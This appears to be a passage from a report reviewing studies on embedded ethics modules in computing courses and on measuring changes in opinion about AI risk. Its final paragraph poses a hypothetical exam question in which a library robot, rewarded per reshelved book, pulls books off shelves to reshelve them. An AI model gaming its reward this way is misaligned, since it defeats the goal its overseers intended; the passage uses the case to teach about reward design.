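Dougherty suggests raising the subject in a fifteen-minute discussion after students have proved Rice's theorem, a standard result in courses on the theory of computing. According to the theorem, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given kind of behavior. No checker can therefore determine for every possible AI system whether it will behave as intended. The theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular system is safe, which would be a good point for the class to discuss.

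That proposal would reach students whom current ethics programs tend to miss. Dougherty examined the modules from 2017 to 2023 in Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, which brings ethics into computing courses, and found some in every major branch of computer science except theory. Dougherty argues for this way of teaching but hasn't tested it on students.

### What two sessions of ethics can change

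Most of the evidence on teaching comes from embedded modules, which are short ethics lessons within technical courses. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, examines modules in five courses at Northeastern University in fall 2021. Each module took at most two class periods. In an introductory AI course, students discussed whom a self-driving car should protect in a crash, listed the people such cars would affect, and looked for sources of bias in tools such as face recognition.

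The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most flattering ones later. Students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after the module. Of 416 students, 189 gave usable answers both times:

| Statement, in short | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values enter technology design at many points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 |
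| Designers should consider the morality of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 |
| Any legal design choice is morally acceptable | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 |
| Designers need help from experts in other fields | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 |
| Before enrolling, I was sure I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 |

The last statement, which is about the past, was a check. An ethics lesson shouldn't have affected responses to it, but agreement still rose by 0.08. Agreement with the statements about morality and outside experts changed by about the same amount, so those changes may have had nothing to do with the module. The changes on values and on the law were larger, and both remained statistically significant when the researchers compared them with the check.

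Before the module, 64% of students had already given the highest possible rating to considering the morality of each choice. That is encouraging for the profession, but it left little room for improvement, which makes the module hard to evaluate.

Afterward, students also gave an average rating of 4.13 to the claim that the module had made them better at noticing ethical implications, and 4.03 to the claim that it had motivated them to address ethical problems at work. To check whether students were just being polite, the researchers asked whether the module had improved their programming, and the average was only 2.58. This is a sensible check, but a student who wanted to please the instructor could still have agreed with the plausible claims and rejected the implausible one.

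Northeastern's study had no comparison group, so something else in those weeks, such as a scandal in the news or another course, could have changed students' views. It also didn't test whether students could handle an ethical problem. They completed graded assignments, but the researchers didn't use the grades to measure progress.

### Confidence, and how long it lasts

Researchers at the University of Toronto have followed students for longer. The Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations* summarizes three of their studies. In the first, from 2022, two modules in an early programming course significantly increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in identifying and discussing ethical issues.

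The second, from 2023, looked at students who took modules in more than one course. More modules weren't necessarily better, and a modest number spread over the degree seemed to be enough. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) gives more detail about research comparing one module with several. Extra modules in the same semester didn't raise students' confidence further. Students' scores on a survey of interest and confidence fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level.

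If AI-SEP works the same way, a department might do better to teach one of the unit's three hours in each of three years than to teach all three in one week. That would fit the AI subcommittee's advice to spread the unit out. But the Toronto modules covered computing ethics in general, and confidence may fade at a different rate than knowledge.

In the third study, from 2024, students described their experiences in work placements. The results suggest that modules can help students recognize and deal with ethical issues at work. This outcome matters most, but the evidence depends partly on students' own accounts, which leave out any problems they didn't notice.

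*Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) compared survey respondents who had had ethics training with those who hadn't. Training was associated with a stronger sense of personal effectiveness, with a regression coefficient of 0.30. The coefficient for valuing ethics training was only 0.11. Training may have made people feel more effective, or confident people may have been more likely to choose it.

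Confidence is useful if it gets a junior programmer to speak up in a meeting, but it isn't a skill. A programmer who gains confidence without getting better at spotting problems might even do harm by assuring her colleagues that she has checked their hiring software and found it fair.

### One course that measured reasoning

*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) came closer to measuring skill. The study added ethics to a machine learning course at the University of Colorado Boulder in spring 2024. Students predicted breast cancer survival and considered whether the model would treat different groups equally. They also applied explainability methods to an object recognition network. For a team project, they built a model to detect depression from speech, checked whether it revealed private information and tried to reduce its bias.

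The students answered the same survey in the first and last weeks. It had 28 statements to rate and three essay questions about AI in situations such as medical diagnosis and hiring. The ratings did not change significantly. The average depth of the essays rose from 1.4 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 3, a small but statistically significant gain.

This result is almost the reverse of Northeastern's, where students' attitudes changed but nobody measured their reasoning. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different statements. Attitudes and reasoning need separate tests, since a department that had used only the 28 ratings would have concluded that the semester's work had no effect.

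The gain in depth has several possible explanations. Only 33 of the 86 students answered both surveys, and most of them were graduate students. They saw the same questions twice, so some may have thought about them in between. Students who spend a semester on machine learning may write better essays about it even without any ethics teaching. The second survey came just after the course ended, so it couldn't measure whether the gain lasted.

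### Teaching ethics together or apart

None of these trials tests the AI subcommittee's assumption that students learn more when they study ethics alongside technical methods. Testing it would require a comparison with students who spent the same amount of time on ethics in separate lessons. A trial of one approach alone can show that it helped, but not that it helped more than the other would have.

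Northeastern's modules don't quite match the advice either. Faculty with joint posts in philosophy and computer science taught them in separate sessions, some with little help from the course's regular instructor. The topics suited each course, but the format is still fairly close to the single class session on ethics that Eaton and Epstein wanted to avoid. Colorado's homework matches the advice better, so the best evidence on the kind of teaching CS2023 recommends comes from 33 students in one course.

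A better trial wouldn't be very expensive. A university could randomly assign students to two sections of an AI course, each with three hours on ethics. The instructor would teach ethics through short discussions attached to the technical lessons in one section and in three separate classes in the other. Three months later, both groups would get an unfamiliar case, such as software that ranks apartment repairs by the number of complaints. Graders who didn't know which section each student came from would count the problems the student found. A good answer might point out that tenants who don't speak the landlord's language will complain less and wait longer.

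### Opinions about AI risk

There seems to be no comparable trial of AI safety teaching. Two studies measured people's opinions before and after they heard or read about the subject, but neither took place in a course.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from 89 people who attended an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% afterward, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. These people had chosen to attend, and 57% had already put the risk at 40% or higher. A required class would include many students with little interest in the subject, who might react quite differently.

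AI experts' views changed less in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a study in which they read short texts about AI safety. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the data were too weak to show that the readings caused this. They responded most favorably to an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment.

A change of opinion is a poor measure of teaching. A persuasive speaker on the other side might have lowered the Harvard audience's estimates without teaching them any less. A student who still thinks extinction is very unlikely, but can now explain which step of the argument she rejects, has learned more than one who has only raised her estimate.

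The ethics trials can't fill this gap, because technical safety needs different skills. A student who can list everyone affected by a self-driving car may not know how to find a flaw in its reward function. An instructor could test that skill with a single exam question, such as asking what will go wrong if a library robot earns one point for every book it puts back on a shelf. A good answer is that the robot will pull books off the shelves so that it can put them back.
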